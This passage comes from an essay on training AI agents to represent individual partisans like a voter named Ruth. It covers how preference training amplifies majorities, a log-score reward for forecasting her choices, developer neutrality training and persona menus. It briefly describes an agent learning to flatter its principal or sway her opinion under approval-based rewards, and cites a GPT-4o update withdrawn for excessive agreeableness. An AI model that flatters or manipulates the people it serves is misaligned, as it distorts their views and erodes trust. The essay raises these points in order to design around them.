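where *β* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Shi and Haupt used a *β* of 0.1. If 60% of the pairs prefer A and the model starts with even odds, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A 60% majority has become 98%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers would settle at 60%.

Shi and Haupt's training was short and probably stopped well before this point. But their training data had no explicit demographic details, so the model had little to help it predict which philosophers would dissent. Preference training on partisans whose personas include few details could leave a model with the same problem.

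Ordinary fine-tuning can also destroy variety if its examples are too uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model at each stage of training. One version lost most of its variety in preference training. The other, which learned to reason step by step, had already lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, including 78% on a task designed to bring out different values. The paper attributes this loss to examples that came from only two teacher models. So fine-tuning preserves disagreement when its examples come from many real people rather than a couple of other models.

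### A reward that doesn't teach caricature

An obvious way to train an agent to sound like a Republican is to reward it whenever Republican judges think a fellow Republican wrote its text. This would turn the ideological Turing test into a training goal, and the agent would learn to write whatever the judges expect. If the judges underestimated Republican support for an emissions limit, the agent would learn to oppose the limit on behalf of every Republican, including Ruth, and more training would make it do so more reliably.

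A better reward would depend on the principal's own decisions, which she makes before seeing the agent's work. The agent would state how likely she is to choose each option, and its score would be

score = ln(probability the agent gave to her choice) − ln(share of her party that made that choice)

An agent gets a score of 0 if its only information about a person is how her party splits. Subtracting the party's share doesn't change which forecast is best, but it means that an agent scoring above 0 has information about the person beyond her party's split.

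Suppose 30% of Republicans support the limit. An agent that gives Ruth an 80% chance of supporting it scores ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98, if she does. An agent that gives every Republican a 1% chance scores 0.35 on the seven in ten who oppose the limit and −3.40 on the three in ten who support it. Its average is −0.78, which is worse than it would score by admitting ignorance.

Writing is harder to reward, because approval can also be misleading. If Ruth rates drafts after reading them, the agent may learn to flatter her or to write so fluently that she adopts its opinion. She should therefore state her position and her main reason for it before reading the drafts, and then mark what each one overstates or omits.

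Preference training could use the same material with different pairs. Shi and Haupt paired each view with its opposite, which teaches a model what side a person is on. For Ruth's modest objection to a gun rule, the rejected answer should be the party-line version that turns it into a fight over the Constitution. In a second pair, the rejected answer could be a diluted version that praises the rule. The researchers who trained the models described here did not use such pairs, so we don't know whether they would work.

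### Neutral models and partisan principals

Developers do not train their models mainly to represent partisans. Anthropic says it has rewarded certain traits in Claude since early 2024. One is that nobody should be able to "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" from Claude's answers. Another is that Claude will not produce rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda". Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

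If this training carries over to work Claude does in Ruth's name, it could dilute her views, turning a firm objection to a tax rise into a summary of both sides. A party press office could have more trouble, since much of its ordinary work is rhetoric meant to change people's views.

Anthropic's own goals allow for some of this, since it also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Its standards for political neutrality apply on its own platforms. According to a footnote, API users, who build products on the model, may configure it to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. So the tension is partly about whether the agent is speaking for itself or for the user. It could remain neutral when Ruth asks what it thinks of the tax rise, and argue firmly against the rise in a letter she will sign.

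A developer can change the instructions a model receives, but not what it learned in training. Nobody has measured how much of Claude's trained neutrality remains when it adopts a partisan persona over a long task, and Anthropic's paired prompts don't cover this. Ruth would also probably buy her agent from a company that uses the API, and that company would decide whether she could turn off the neutral manner.

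### Who chooses the slant

US federal guidance, which Andrew Hall quotes in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, makes a similar exception. It encourages companies to build models that are neutral by default, and tells developers not to intentionally encode partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

An agent that opposes a tax rise because Ruth told it to seems to fall within the exception. It is less clear whether the exception applies when she says only that she is a Republican and the agent infers that she opposes the emissions limit, because she prompted partisanship in general but not that judgement. The quoted rule also concerns what the end user can see, and the council officer who reads her submission isn't the end user.

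Hall argues that companies should let people choose a political perspective openly rather than infer one from their past conversations. He points to April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. He thinks a model that guesses what people want to hear about politics will tend to agree with them, and that they may never notice that its answers favor one side. In his research with Westwood and Grimmer, partisans liked neutral answers best, but preferred their own side's slant to the other's.

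Hall built a prototype that gives a neutral answer, then offers a menu of perspectives, such as libertarian or MAGA. He also sketches other designs, including side-by-side answers and a marketplace where outside groups publish personas. Each would interrupt the user more than silent personalisation does, and he says companies should test how much people mind.

Hall acknowledges that the personas on such a menu could be caricatures. He suggests that political groups could help write them, or companies could base them on the speeches of well-known politicians. Either approach would make the source clear, but the personas would reflect the views of a party's leaders and activists, which are more consistent with one another than those of its voters. One reader of the post asked for a way for users to describe their politics in their own words, for example as socially progressive but economically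 conservative.

That would suit Ruth better than choosing "Republican" from a menu, which would bring back the label that caused the problem. Michailidis and colleagues found that removing party labels made simulated partisans less hostile, and an agent working from a good interview may hardly need them. An agent could offer an open choice by showing her a page that lists the position it will take for her on each issue and whether she stated it or the agent guessed it. Ruth could keep its position on taxes, correct the guess about drug prices, and tell the agent to ask her before it votes on anything to do with guns.
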